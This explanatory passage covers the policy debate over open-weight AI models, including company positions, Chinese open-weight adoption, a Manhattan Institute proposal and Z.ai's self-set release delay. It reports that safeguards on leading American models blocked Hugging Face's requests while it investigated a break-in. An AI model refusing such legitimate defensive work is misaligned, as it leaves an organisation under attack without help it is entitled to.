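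OpenAI earns money from closed models and would benefit from limits on open competitors, which is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them. Anthropic has the same interest and now names safety as its main concern about open weights. But it opposes a blanket ban on them, as does Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

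Supporters of open release answer that restrictions also hurt defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. An organisation under attack has little time to argue with a provider over refusals.

They also argue that limits on American releases would strengthen Chinese developers. A congressional report found that 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Uren finds the report vague about the models' security risks and thinks the United States should build up its own open-weight developers.

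The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and on countering distillation. In return, the developers would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each one passed an independent risk evaluation.

This proposal and Papadatos's position are closer than they appear, since both would allow the release of models that are not dangerous. They leave open how capable a model must be before it is too dangerous to release, and who should decide. One country's rules would have limited effect, because its residents could still download weights published elsewhere. GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer may hold back a model for safety reasons, but Z.ai set the length of the delay itself and ended it after 11 days.
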